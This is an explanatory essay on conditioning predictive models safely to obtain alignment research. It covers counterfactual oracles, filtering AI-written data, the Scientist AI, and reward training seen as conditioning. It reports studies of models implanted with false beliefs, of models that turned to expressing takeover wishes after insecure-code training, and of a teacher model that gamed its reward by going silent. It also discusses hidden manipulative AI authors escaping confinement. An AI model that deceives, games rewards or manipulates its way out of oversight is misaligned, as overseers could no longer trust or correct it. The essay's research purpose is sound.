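Detecting a made-up claim inside a model doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. One classifier relied partly on internal features linked to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented some claims more like suppositions than facts. The classifier may also have picked up on the style of the documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also reports that training on a narrow subject leaves visible traces inside a model. Its test cases include models trained on 40,000 synthetic documents about a single false claim.

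Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combined the two approaches. They trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, on synthetic documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They then gave it claims it had never seen and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the model did so 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000.

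Despite its low figure, the untrained model often acted on the claims, but it then almost always said where they came from. This is close to the behaviour that Hubinger and colleagues hoped for, since they need the model only to answer as if the condition were real, not to forget that someone supplied it. The 86% therefore comes from a harder test than their approach requires.

The trained model gave way under challenge more often than a model trained on documents about one claim. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded it for not mentioning the prompt, which raised the rate further on some tests. They warn that this makes the rate less trustworthy, because the reward was based on the same measure. As a separate check, they looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in what they could decode from the model's internal state. These words appeared often when the untrained model dealt with a false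 claim, but rarely in the trained model. The trained model also kept most of its ability to tell real people and places from invented ones, which models trained on documents about one claim lost.

Claims about events after the model's training data end matter most for a prompt dated 2050. Slocum and colleagues found these among the easiest to implant by training on documents. But when Sutradhar and Roger put such claims in the prompt, their model did worse in every test than models trained on documents about a single claim. The model had no information about these events from training, so it attributed them to the prompt. A scientific breakthrough in 2050 would be much less plausible than the news events in either experiment, and neither tested whether a model can be made to act as if one had happened. Even a model that acted as if somebody had solved a problem would still have to work out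 the solution.

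## Ways to make a trustworthy human author the likelier explanation

A model that treats a prompt's condition as real still has to infer who wrote the text that meets it, and the most likely source may be an AI or a manipulative author. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues collected possible remedies and argued for and against each one, but did not test them. Most would make such an author less likely by changing the prompt or the training data. Others would limit the harm the text can do if its author is an AI.

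### Worlds with fewer AIs

A prompt can report an event that would have slowed or stopped the building of AIs. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster that destroys chip factories, a solar flare, a steep rise in the price of computing or a long slump in AI research. Their most extreme example is a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to keep working for a long time. A milder example is a US ban on exporting designs for AI chips, which would delay production for a few years while companies built new factories.

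An AI that already exists in hiding could fake the reports, so these conditions mainly help against AIs that don't exist yet. Each event is also improbable, so including it in the prompt uses up part of the margin above the floor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people want text from twenty years ahead, n = 0.999, and a new dangerous AI has a 2% chance of appearing each year. The export ban halves this chance, the flare divides it by ten and the war divides it by twenty.

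| Condition | Natural chance | Risk of a new AI in 20 years | Risk of an AI already hidden | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 33% | 0.1% | 33% |
| Export ban | 0.2 | 18% | 0.5% | 19% |
| Solar flare | 0.01 | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| Nuclear war | 0.001 | 2% | 50% | 51% |

The flare looks best here, but these people haven't yet asked for any research. If they also ask for a result with a natural chance of one in ten, the total risk is 52% with the flare, 22% with the export ban and 34% with neither. A milder condition lets them ask for a less likely result at the same total risk.

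### Training only on older text

Training on older text makes it possible to use less likely conditions at the same risk, because a model whose data end earlier has less reason to believe that a powerful AI already exists. Suppose this reduces its prior for a hidden AI from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Someone who accepts a 1% risk of an AI author could then use a condition with a natural chance of one in 1,000, instead of about one in ten.

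People would ask such a model only about the years between the end of its data and the present. The main drawback is having less text to train on. The Ranke-4B models, whose data end by 1946, learned from about a seventh of the text that Tice and colleagues used for a model less than twice as large. No AI wrote any of the text from that period, but the researchers such a model predicts would first have to invent the computer. A later cut-off would keep more of the relevant science but more of the reasons to expect a powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggested building datasets from the text available in 2023, large enough for developers to keep using well into the future.

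Alternatively, developers could train on all the available data and then condition the model on a different past. For example, they could prompt a model trained on data up to 2022 with a report that a nuclear war broke out in 2020. If the model generalised well, people could condition on very long histories without powerful AIs. But the training data includes two years of news that contradicts the war. The model might predict that the text is fiction or that a deceptive AI manipulated the past, or its predictions might drift back towards the events in its training data.

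### Removing text that AIs wrote

Developers could keep recent text, including the large amount about AIs, but remove everything that an AI wrote. Hubinger and colleagues hope that the model would then learn to predict only human writing, even in a world full of AIs.

In the earlier example of the breakthrough paper, if a filter removed 99% of the AI's papers and the model learned the new proportions, the AI's share after the strict check would fall from 82% to about 4%, leaving the human researcher and the forger with 48% each. But a filter probably misses excellent AI papers more often than poor ones, because they look more like an expert's work. If it missed one in ten of the AI papers that pass the check, the AI's share would be 31%.

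A filter that lets some AI text through also teaches the model that such text is rare rather than absent. Even with a perfect filter, the model might not learn the intended rule, because nobody understands well how models generalise from the way developers collected their data. A hidden AI could also get humans to write its text.

The filter would be much harder to build now than in 2023. If 89% of biomedical papers in December 2025 had some help from a language model, as Holzwarth and colleagues estimated, removing them would delete most of that month's biomedical research. Keeping the papers in which an AI only corrected the English would make the rule that the model is supposed to learn less clear.

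Developers could instead remove text that makes hidden AIs seem likely, whoever wrote it. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* considers this and notes that it would also make the model less capable. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing most text about AI reduced misaligned choices. This suggests that such filtering can change a model's expectations, but it doesn't show that the model would stop predicting AI authors.

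### Conditioning on safer AIs

A prompt can also allow for an AI author but make that AI more likely to be harmless, for example by reporting that all the major developers have adopted a safer method. Hubinger and colleagues mention one such method, whole brain emulation, which runs a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer.

In the earlier calculation, the risk of a malign AI author was 8.2%. Suppose the report about safer methods halves the share of malign AIs. If the report has a natural chance of one in five and n = 0.999, it lowers this risk to 4.1% and raises the risk of a hidden AI from 0.1% to 0.5%. But if its natural chance were one in a hundred, the risk of a hidden AI would rise to 9%, an increase larger than the reduction in the risk of a malign AI author.

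Hubinger and colleagues think a prompt that says how people in the predicted world build AIs could be especially helpful when those people use predictive models themselves. The model may then predict a model that predicts another model, and the chain may end with an AI that has goals. The prompt gives the user some influence over what kind of AI that is.

### Answers that nobody reads

An AI can't manipulate people with a text that nobody reads. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use this idea to design a "counterfactual oracle". An oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. As a worst case, they assume it is far more intelligent than people, cares only about its reward, and could get the highest reward by talking its way out of confinement.

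Their design relies on a rare random event, an erasure, which hides the oracle's answer from everyone. After an erasure, an automatic system waits to see what happens, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the operators shut the oracle down without a reward and only then read the answer. So

reward = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity people asked about, o is the answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. One such score is −(F − o)². The oracle's best answer is the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating a reader gains it nothing, because it gets no reward when there are readers. In the earlier share-price example, it would answer 100, the price without any prediction, instead of the self-fulfilling 40 or 120.

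Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. The profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the prediction. If people saw it, a company's profit became 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from erasures, and its error after erasures fell to zero. Its published predictions stayed wrong, which is an intended tradeoff of the design. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 when the network publicly predicted 6. To be right in public, the network would have had to predict 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

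This method works only for questions whose answers can be scored automatically. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be ready to test it after an erasure. They can't ask a second oracle the same question instead, because the first might predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. A request for a research paper is even harder to score, because people may never write the paper if they don't read the oracle's answer.

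*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) attributes the design's safety to the oracle's reward, which depends only on the world where nobody reads the answer. The oracle therefore has no incentive to influence the real world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so people don't have to discard real answers.

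Pretraining already resembles this design, because it scores a model only on text that people wrote before the model predicted it. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* suggests using only this kind of training, but notes that developers then couldn't train the model on people's ratings of its answers, and that the model might be worse at predicting a future in which everyone uses it.

A person could also use the idea in a prompt, by conditioning the model on the random number for which people have agreed to ignore the prediction. If the model assigns no chance to interference with the random number generator, this number is equally likely in natural and manipulated worlds, so the odds of a hidden AI don't change. But suppose the model assigns a 1% chance that a hidden AI, if there is one, controls the generator or the report of its result. A number with a natural chance of one in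 a thousand is then 11 times as likely in a manipulated world, which raises the odds of a hidden AI 11-fold. A number with a natural chance of one in ten raises them by only 9%. People would therefore be safer if they committed to ignoring a tenth of the answers instead of a thousandth.

### Accepting only what a computer can check

If a computer can check the whole answer, it matters much less who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues doubted that computers could check much of what people want, but there is less reason for that doubt in mathematics now that many of OpenAI's manuscripts have Lean proofs.

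A proof checker verifies only the formal statement it receives, so in the Navier–Stokes case the paper's own argument went unchecked. The person asking can reduce this problem by writing the formal statement before the model writes the proof. But a theorem that a training method produces safe AIs would rest on assumptions about real networks, and a proof checker can't test those assumptions.

The proof could still harm someone who reads it. If people instead learn only whether the checker accepted it, they receive one bit of information. This is close to Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. But much of a proof's value to mathematicians is in its method, which they can learn only by reading the proof.

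A short list of answers can also be useful when nobody can write a proof. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the oracle chooses which research project to fund from a list. People fund that project and another one picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The reward must cover only one question at a time, because otherwise the oracle could give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous together.

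### Splitting the work

People can keep each request modest by splitting a large problem into parts and having the model predict a short piece of research on each. If each run has an independent chance p of predicting a manipulative author, the chance that at least one of k runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each request independently has a 1% chance of a bad outcome, the chance of at least one is about 10% over ten requests and 63% over 100. Keeping the total risk below 5% would allow at most five requests.

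Repeating each request and taking a majority vote would help if one bad answer did no harm. With p = 10%, the majority of three runs is bad 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9%. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a single run could be catastrophic, for example if the model predicts that a malign AI would hack the computer it runs on. Voting also requires answers that people can compare, such as a number or a choice from a list. Papers are harder to compare, because two may reach the same conclusion by different arguments, only one of which is flawed.

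Several answers can also be more dangerous together than alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that any message of up to five bits is safe, and that people want a ten-bit answer, which is one of 1,024 possibilities. If they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest, the two oracles could cooperate to give a harmful ten-bit answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding each answer before asking the next question. Predicted authors in separate runs might cooperate in the same way if they reason alike, so people who split a problem should check each part before combining them.

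Some problems can't be split up because each step needs the result of the one before. People then have to feed each answer into the next prompt, which makes every prompt less likely than the last. Suppose n = 0.999 and each new piece of research has a one in ten chance of already existing naturally when the predicted period begins. The chance that the world is manipulated is 1% after one piece, 9% after two, 50% after three and 91% after four.

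Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model for promising ways to divide up the alignment problem, or for advice on which observations to condition it on. Human researchers are more likely to make progress on these questions than to solve the whole problem, so the model is more likely to predict a human author. But the model could predict that the researchers never find a safe way to use predictive models. Developers who had spent years on this approach might then have wasted their lead over less careful competitors.

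### Simulating a plan or carrying it out

The safest course may be to do the work without the model. A group with a plan for solving the alignment problem can carry it out, or it can condition the model on the plan having succeeded and read the predicted solution. Lucassen and Hubinger compare these two options.

They assume that our own world is natural, since otherwise we have already lost. Let c be the chance that the plan succeeds if people carry it out. This is also the natural chance of the condition "the plan succeeded". Using the formula with n and c, and assuming that a natural prediction always contains a usable solution, simulating is better when

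nc / (nc + 1 − n) > c

Dividing by c and multiplying out gives n > nc + 1 − n, so

n > 1 / (2 − c)

Simulating a plan is better than carrying it out only if n is above 0.53 for a plan with a 10% chance of success, or above 0.91 for one with a 90% chance. Someone with a poor plan should therefore simulate it even if the model considers a natural world only slightly more likely than not, but an excellent plan should usually be carried out. Lucassen and Hubinger thought in 2022 that simulating would usually be better, unless people had a very good plan or the training data were recent enough to push n below one half.

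They also consider a plan with two independent steps, an easy one that succeeds 90% of the time and a hard one that succeeds 10% of the time. With n = 0.9, the chances of success are as follows.

| What people do | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate both steps together | 0.081 / 0.181 | 0.45 |
| Carry out the easy step, simulate the hard one | 0.9 × 0.09 / 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Simulate the steps in separate runs | (0.81 / 0.91) × (0.09 / 0.19) | 0.42 |
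| Simulate the easy step, carry out the hard one | (0.81 / 0.91) × 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Carry out both steps | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 |

Nearly all the gain comes from simulating the hard step. Lucassen and Hubinger note that simulating both steps together always beats mixing simulation with real work. Some algebra shows that it also beats simulating them in separate runs only when the chances of the two steps add up to more than 2 − 1/n, which is 0.89 here. If both steps had a 10% chance, separate runs would succeed 22% of the time and a joint run only 8%. Separate runs do better in that case, even though they face the risk of a hidden AI twice, because a joint run has to condition on both unlikely steps at once.

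The result depends heavily on the assumption that a natural prediction contains a usable solution. If the model gets the solution right only one time in five, simulating both steps together succeeds 9% of the time, the same as actually carrying them out. Nobody knows how often a model would get it right.

The comparison also treats all failures as equally bad. A failed plan may leave time to try another, while Lucassen and Hubinger assume that reading a manipulative text is immediately fatal. They therefore add a rule for groups that have an alternative to the simulation. No simulation is worth running if

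c < odds of a hidden AI × odds that the alternative succeeds

With n = 0.9, the odds of a hidden AI are one to nine. If the alternative has an 80% chance of success, that is odds of four to one, so c has to be at least 0.44 to match it. The alternative can be to stop simulating and let events take their course. Stopping becomes more attractive as research from earlier runs improves the outlook, and at some point people should stop.

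The risk worth taking also depends on how likely people are to solve the alignment problem before dangerous AI arrives. Lucassen and Hubinger imagine that a solution will take 35 years on average and that dangerous AI will arrive in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two times are independent, the solution comes first about 8% of the time. Simulations that save five years raise this to 24%, so they are worth running even at a risk of nearly two in three. If people already had a 92% chance, saving five years would raise it to 98%, which would justify a risk of at most about 6%.

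A plan can also be worth simulating without being a good plan in reality, because the researchers in the predicted world only have to write the solution down, even if they are too late to use it. But a plan whose main result is a treaty or a community of skilled researchers is a poor choice, because the reader receives only text.

### Asking for less

An unlikely condition adds risk even if the model can't produce the work. Asking a weak model for a full solution to the alignment problem makes an AI author more plausible without making the answer better. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise asking for no more than the model can do. People could test a list of conditions, each less likely than the one before, and stop when the results no longer improve.

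But to see that quality has stopped rising, they have to go one step too far. Suppose the condition that just brings out the model's best work has a small risk R, and each step makes the condition k times less likely and therefore about k times riskier. The risks of all the runs, including the extra one, then add up to about

R × k² / (k − 1)

This is about 11R if each condition is a tenth as likely as the last, and lowest, at 4R, if each is half as likely. Quality is also hard to measure. People can use questions whose answers they already know, but the model may have seen the answers in training. On open questions, they can measure only apparent quality, which may keep rising because the predicted author has changed from an honest researcher to a persuasive AI.

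Even careful conditioning can't get work better than the best that any group of humans could do, because only an AI could have written anything better. Hubinger and colleagues call this limit the "max human" level. They hope that the first models able to transform the world will have useful abilities below it, which people could use to align the next, more capable models.

The amount of work matters as well as its quality. A small group of mathematicians could plausibly have found any one of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026. A group that produced all 372 sets of results at once would be much less plausible, so a prompt that asked for all of them would suggest an AI author.

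Predicting only humans has other drawbacks. If someone asks the model whether it is human, it should say yes, because the person it is predicting would. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having it predict a human pretending to be an AI, but such a person might realise why they are pretending. Alternatively, a second model could rewrite the answers. Asking a model to reason step by step also becomes riskier as AIs improve, because good reasoning is then more likely to have come from an AI.

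### Explaining a text instead of continuing it

All of these remedies still use a model that predicts documents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the nonprofit LawZero, and his co-authors proposed the Scientist AI, which would estimate whether statements are true instead of predicting what people would write next. The paper points out that telling a language model to make only true statements doesn't guarantee that it will, because some people given that instruction lie or make mistakes. The Scientist AI would treat what someone wrote as an observation and the truth of the claim as one possible hidden cause of it.

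*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, before training, a program would rewrite the data as statements that are either true or false. A forum post claiming X would become "this author asserted X", with its source and date. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations would appear as plain facts. During training, a component called the Explainer would propose reasons for each assertion, always including "X is true". The Predictor would learn the probabilities of all these statements. People could then ask how probable X is, as well as how probable it is that somebody would say X.

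Given only the title of the earlier paper that claims to solve a famous problem, a language model would write a fake about 99% of the time. A Scientist AI that had learned the same proportions would report a probability of about 1% that the claim is true instead of writing a paper, so the reader would not get a fake.

The approach could also get around the floor, which exists because a hidden AI can fake any observation. If the Predictor understood plain statements of fact, someone could include "no powerful AI exists" as a condition. A hidden AI could fake evidence for this but couldn't make it true. The Predictor would have to learn what such statements mean in areas where its data are almost entirely people's claims. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn this because one fact can explain many claims, but they call this an assumption that experiments have to confirm.

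A system that estimates probabilities doesn't write proofs or papers by itself. Bengio and colleagues would add ordinary code, which they call a scaffold, to propose candidates, consult the Predictor, and hold back any output whose predicted harm was too high. The scaffold would also handle predictions that change their own outcome. The Predictor would estimate what would happen if people published each possible answer. If several answers would come true, the scaffold would choose among them by rules that people can inspect. In the share-price example, people would decide in advance how to choose between 40 and 120.

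*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a Scientist AI could exceed human ability. A Go program trained only on expert games can learn to play like the best humans, but AlphaGo surpassed them by training on games it generated from the rules. A Scientist AI would similarly learn theories of how the world works and train on examples generated from them. But the rules of Go fit on a page, and nobody had to discover them from data. The paper acknowledges that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on theories that covered narrow subjects and were short enough for small networks to generate.

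The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Training would never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, only for fitting a fixed set of data. Bengio and colleagues then prove, under their assumptions, that

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is an upper limit on how common dangerous Predictors are among randomly initialised ones with the same training error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training selects for danger. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the bound would be one in a billion. The bound is only as reliable as the arguments for R and C, and an optimiser that arose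 inside the network for other reasons could make C large. They reply that such an optimiser would still have to produce the rare pattern of errors.

The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse accurate answers. The paper also lists requirements for the program that rewrites the data but doesn't give a finished algorithm. It doesn't fully solve the problem of reading a model's hidden estimates either, since the network may hold some that it can't express in language. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

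In the short term, the 2025 proposal would fine-tune an existing model to estimate the harm that another AI's output could do. Such a guardrail could also screen a base model's predicted papers before anyone reads them. It would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks, so a guardrail for a superhuman predictor would also need to be superhuman. Building the full system from scratch would be expensive, and LawZero has raised about $35 million, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

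## What training by reward changes

Most of these remedies assume that people steer a model with prompts. Developers now do much of the steering with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The superhuman results of 2025 and 2026, including the new mathematics, came mainly from models with a lot of this training rather than from clever prompts to base models.

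The earlier arguments still apply if training by reward only makes the model predict text as if a fixed condition came before every prompt. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the rewards reflect people's preferences between answers. They thought it plausible but uncertain. The alternative is that training has turned the model into an agent that pursues its own goal and may hide it. People could make a predictive model safer by choosing a reward that selects a safe condition, but this wouldn't stop an agent from pursuing its goal.

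### Reward as reweighting

The mathematical case for the hypothesis comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Let r(x) be the reward for a text x. If training maximised only the average reward, the ideal model would write the highest-scoring text every time, even if the scores perfectly reflected what people want. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the base model, and maximise

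average r(x) − β × KL(trained model, base model)

where β sets the price of departing. The best possible model is then

P_trained(x) = P_base(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, we can rewrite the quantity being maximised as

β log Z − β × KL(trained model, reweighted base model)

Training can't change Z, and the KL divergence is zero when the two models are the same and positive otherwise, so the reweighted base model maximizes the objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that the result was already known from work that treats choosing actions as statistical inference.

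Suppose a base model gives a cautious answer to a question 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and raters score the cautious answer 0 and the bold one 2.

| β | Factor for the bold answer, exp(2/β) | Bold answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

With β = 1, the trained model's average reward is 0.90 and its penalty is 0.41, for a net score of 0.49. The unchanged base model would score 0.20, and a model that always gave the bold answer would score 2 − 2.30 = −0.30.

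This is also Bayes' rule. If every reward is zero or negative, exp(r(x)) can be treated as the probability that the text x meets some condition. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the condition is that the text is inoffensive, so training produces the base model conditioned on inoffensive text. Any reward with a maximum fits this form, because subtracting the maximum from every reward makes them all zero or negative without changing the result.

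In the example with β = 1, the bold answer always meets the condition and the cautious one meets it 13.5% of the time. The base model meets it with probability p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.135, or about 0.22. The bold answer becomes 1/p, or about 4.5, times as likely, which is the most the earlier bound allows.

### What high reward selects

The earlier worries also apply when the condition is high reward. In the breakthrough paper example, there were ten AIs and 1,000 forgers for each human author. If raters score the forgeries 7 points below the other papers and β = 1, the forgers' weight falls from 1,000 to 0.9, and the AIs' share rises to 84%, about the same as after the strict check.

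A reward can also favour a manipulative author over an honest one. If the manipulative author is a thousand times rarer but writes answers that raters score 7 points higher, the reward multiplies its relative odds by exp(7), about 1,100. The two authors then become about equally likely.

People can at least read the condition in a prompt, but nobody writes down the condition a reward imposes. They could estimate how unlikely that condition is by scoring samples from the base model, but this wouldn't show which source it favours. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness could select "This is a very helpful AI" or "This is an AI pretending to be helpful", because both would score well.

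Hubinger and colleagues also worry about reinforcement learning because it trains a model on its own outputs. Those outputs weren't recorded from the world, so the training data no longer correspond to any real process that the model could be predicting. This makes the model more likely to imitate AIs and to make predictions that come true only because people read them. They think that selecting high-scoring outputs and training the model to predict them has essentially the same effect as reinforcement learning.

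The scores are imperfect. In two studies cited by Korbak and colleagues, pairs of raters agreed 68% and 72% of the time. Developers usually train a second model to predict raters' preferences, and the original model can learn to exploit its mistakes. If rating errors have heavy tails, very high scores may mostly reflect error.

### Why staying close to the base model may not be enough

Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty for departing from the base model is a weak safeguard when the base model only imitates the people we trust. The imitator assigns some probability to acts that those people would never commit. A system that commits such an act at the imitator's rate has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the trusted people.

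Their main theorem concerns events that have never happened before in the system's history. After any such event, some way of acting earns almost the highest possible reward from then on and stays within a certain KL divergence of the imitator. The limit on this divergence depends mainly on how long a program has to be to describe the reward and the event, so it can be small when both are simple. It doesn't depend on how long the system continues to act.

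The proof uses the earlier point that an ideal imitator gives some probability to a sudden change in people's behaviour after such an event. If the change takes 30 bits to describe, that probability is at least about one in a billion. A system whose total KL divergence from the imitator is limited to 21 nats can then make the change certain, because exp(21) is slightly more than a billion. After the change, the system can continue the new behaviour while adding almost nothing to the KL divergence, because the imitator now gives that behaviour a high probability.

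The experiment with Mixtral-8x7B showed a similar pattern. Cohen and colleagues had a system play a teacher in a written conversation, with the base model as the student. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it no longer constrained the system once the system found a strategy that earned enough reward. They then gave each 256-token conversation a total budget of 10 or 20 nats.

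With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns and switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it moved towards silence but couldn't force it. By the earlier formula, conditioning on an event with a probability of one in 22,000 uses about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you."

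In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total divergence budget had at least as large a share of empty turns, even though the budget per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

The experiment doesn't confirm the whole argument. According to the theory, strategies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe, which makes them hard for an imitator to rule out. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward, and it happened to score well in this experiment.

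Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator of trusted people that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible hypotheses, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of those hypotheses correctly describes the trusted people, a system within a given KL divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the people themselves. But the imitator might often stop to ask for help, and nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues also accept that ruling out very inhuman behaviour could limit how far the system surpasses people.

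### Assistants as characters

The best evidence for the conditioning hypothesis is that small amounts of training can change an assistant's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. In another case, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century.

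Both results make sense if the model treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance that the Assistant is malicious, and expects a malicious assistant to write insecure code half the time and a well-meaning one to write it 1% of the time. One example of insecure code raises the chance to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. But if the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the example wouldn't help the model tell them apart. When developers tested this by adding such a request to the training prompts, the same insecure code no longer produced a broadly harmful model.

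Researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that became more active after harmful training of this kind. Strengthening the feature made the bad behaviour more common, and weakening it made the behaviour less common. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the training seems to have drawn on a type of character the model could already represent.

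A trained assistant also still predicts ordinary text when there is no conversation to continue. Claude Opus 4.6, given a bare request for a poem about cats, continued it as part of a file from a programming notebook. But Marks and colleagues found an exception when they wrote a user's message that offered the assistant one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, and stopped before the result. In one example, heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicting the user's words, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model usually gave the two sides about equal chances.

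A fair coin doesn't depend on the Assistant's preferences, so training taught the model more than what the Assistant is like. The model could still be a predictor that now predicts a story in which things go the Assistant's way. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the question. They find it useful to think of an assistant as a character, but they think it is somewhat too strong to say that further training is simply conditioning.

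### Abilities the base model lacks

Further training may also create abilities that no prompt could bring out. Marks and colleagues cite one 2025 finding against this and one for it. Language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, which suggests that later training mostly brings out what is already there. But small models trained further on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. Networks with no base model to condition have also reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, starting from random parameters and using reinforcement learning alone, without ever seeing a human game.

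A model trained by reward could match the reweighting formula exactly even though its training had built a new skill. Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, one of which wins, and a base model that can't tell them apart gives each the same probability. If the winning move earns 0, the others earn −10, and β = 1, the reweighted model plays the winning move 99.9% of the time. The knowledge of which move wins comes entirely from whoever checked the moves. To win in a position nobody has checked, the network has to learn to find such moves itself.

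Training on rewards from a proof checker or the result of a game isn't subject to the "max human" limit. This also removes a safeguard, because work beyond that limit can't be a prediction of human work, even if it sounds like a human wrote it.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which training by reward could turn a predictor into an agent. First, to predict people who pursue goals, a network needs some internal machinery for pursuing goals. If the reward covers only a narrow kind of answer, training may discard the rest of the predicted character and use this machinery directly. Second, the condition under which the network's predictions earn the reward may take a long description. A prompt would supply that description, but with training by reward the network has to store it in its parameters. An agent that has a simple goal and works out what the reward requires might take less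 space, so training could favour it.

They suggest mixing ordinary pretraining text into the later training, so that the network still has to predict all kinds of documents, or using the KL penalty. Marks and colleagues write that developers greatly expanded later training during 2025, and that thinking of the assistant as a character seemed to predict its behaviour as well as before. They call this an impression, and expect that far more training could weaken the case that later training only brings out abilities the network already has.

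### AIs that do alignment research

The original aim of getting alignment research from a model came closest to being met in August 2026, without using an imaginary author. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that look for ways to correct known faults in other models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) had already reported that such agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

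Chen and colleagues chose ten faults, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy) and exploiting flaws in a reward. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed, averaged over the tests so that a method had to improve all of them. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test data, and methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions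 did not count.

The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting rewards) of the gap. They also improved results on another test for each fault, one the agents never saw, and on models with up to 4.7 times as many parameters.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents averaged 85% of the gap closed over several runs, while six researchers' methods averaged 20%. These averages exaggerate the difference, because the agents' figure included only the best of about 150 methods from each run, while the human figure included every idea. The agents' best method was only about a fifth better than the best human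 one. The researchers also couldn't test and improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

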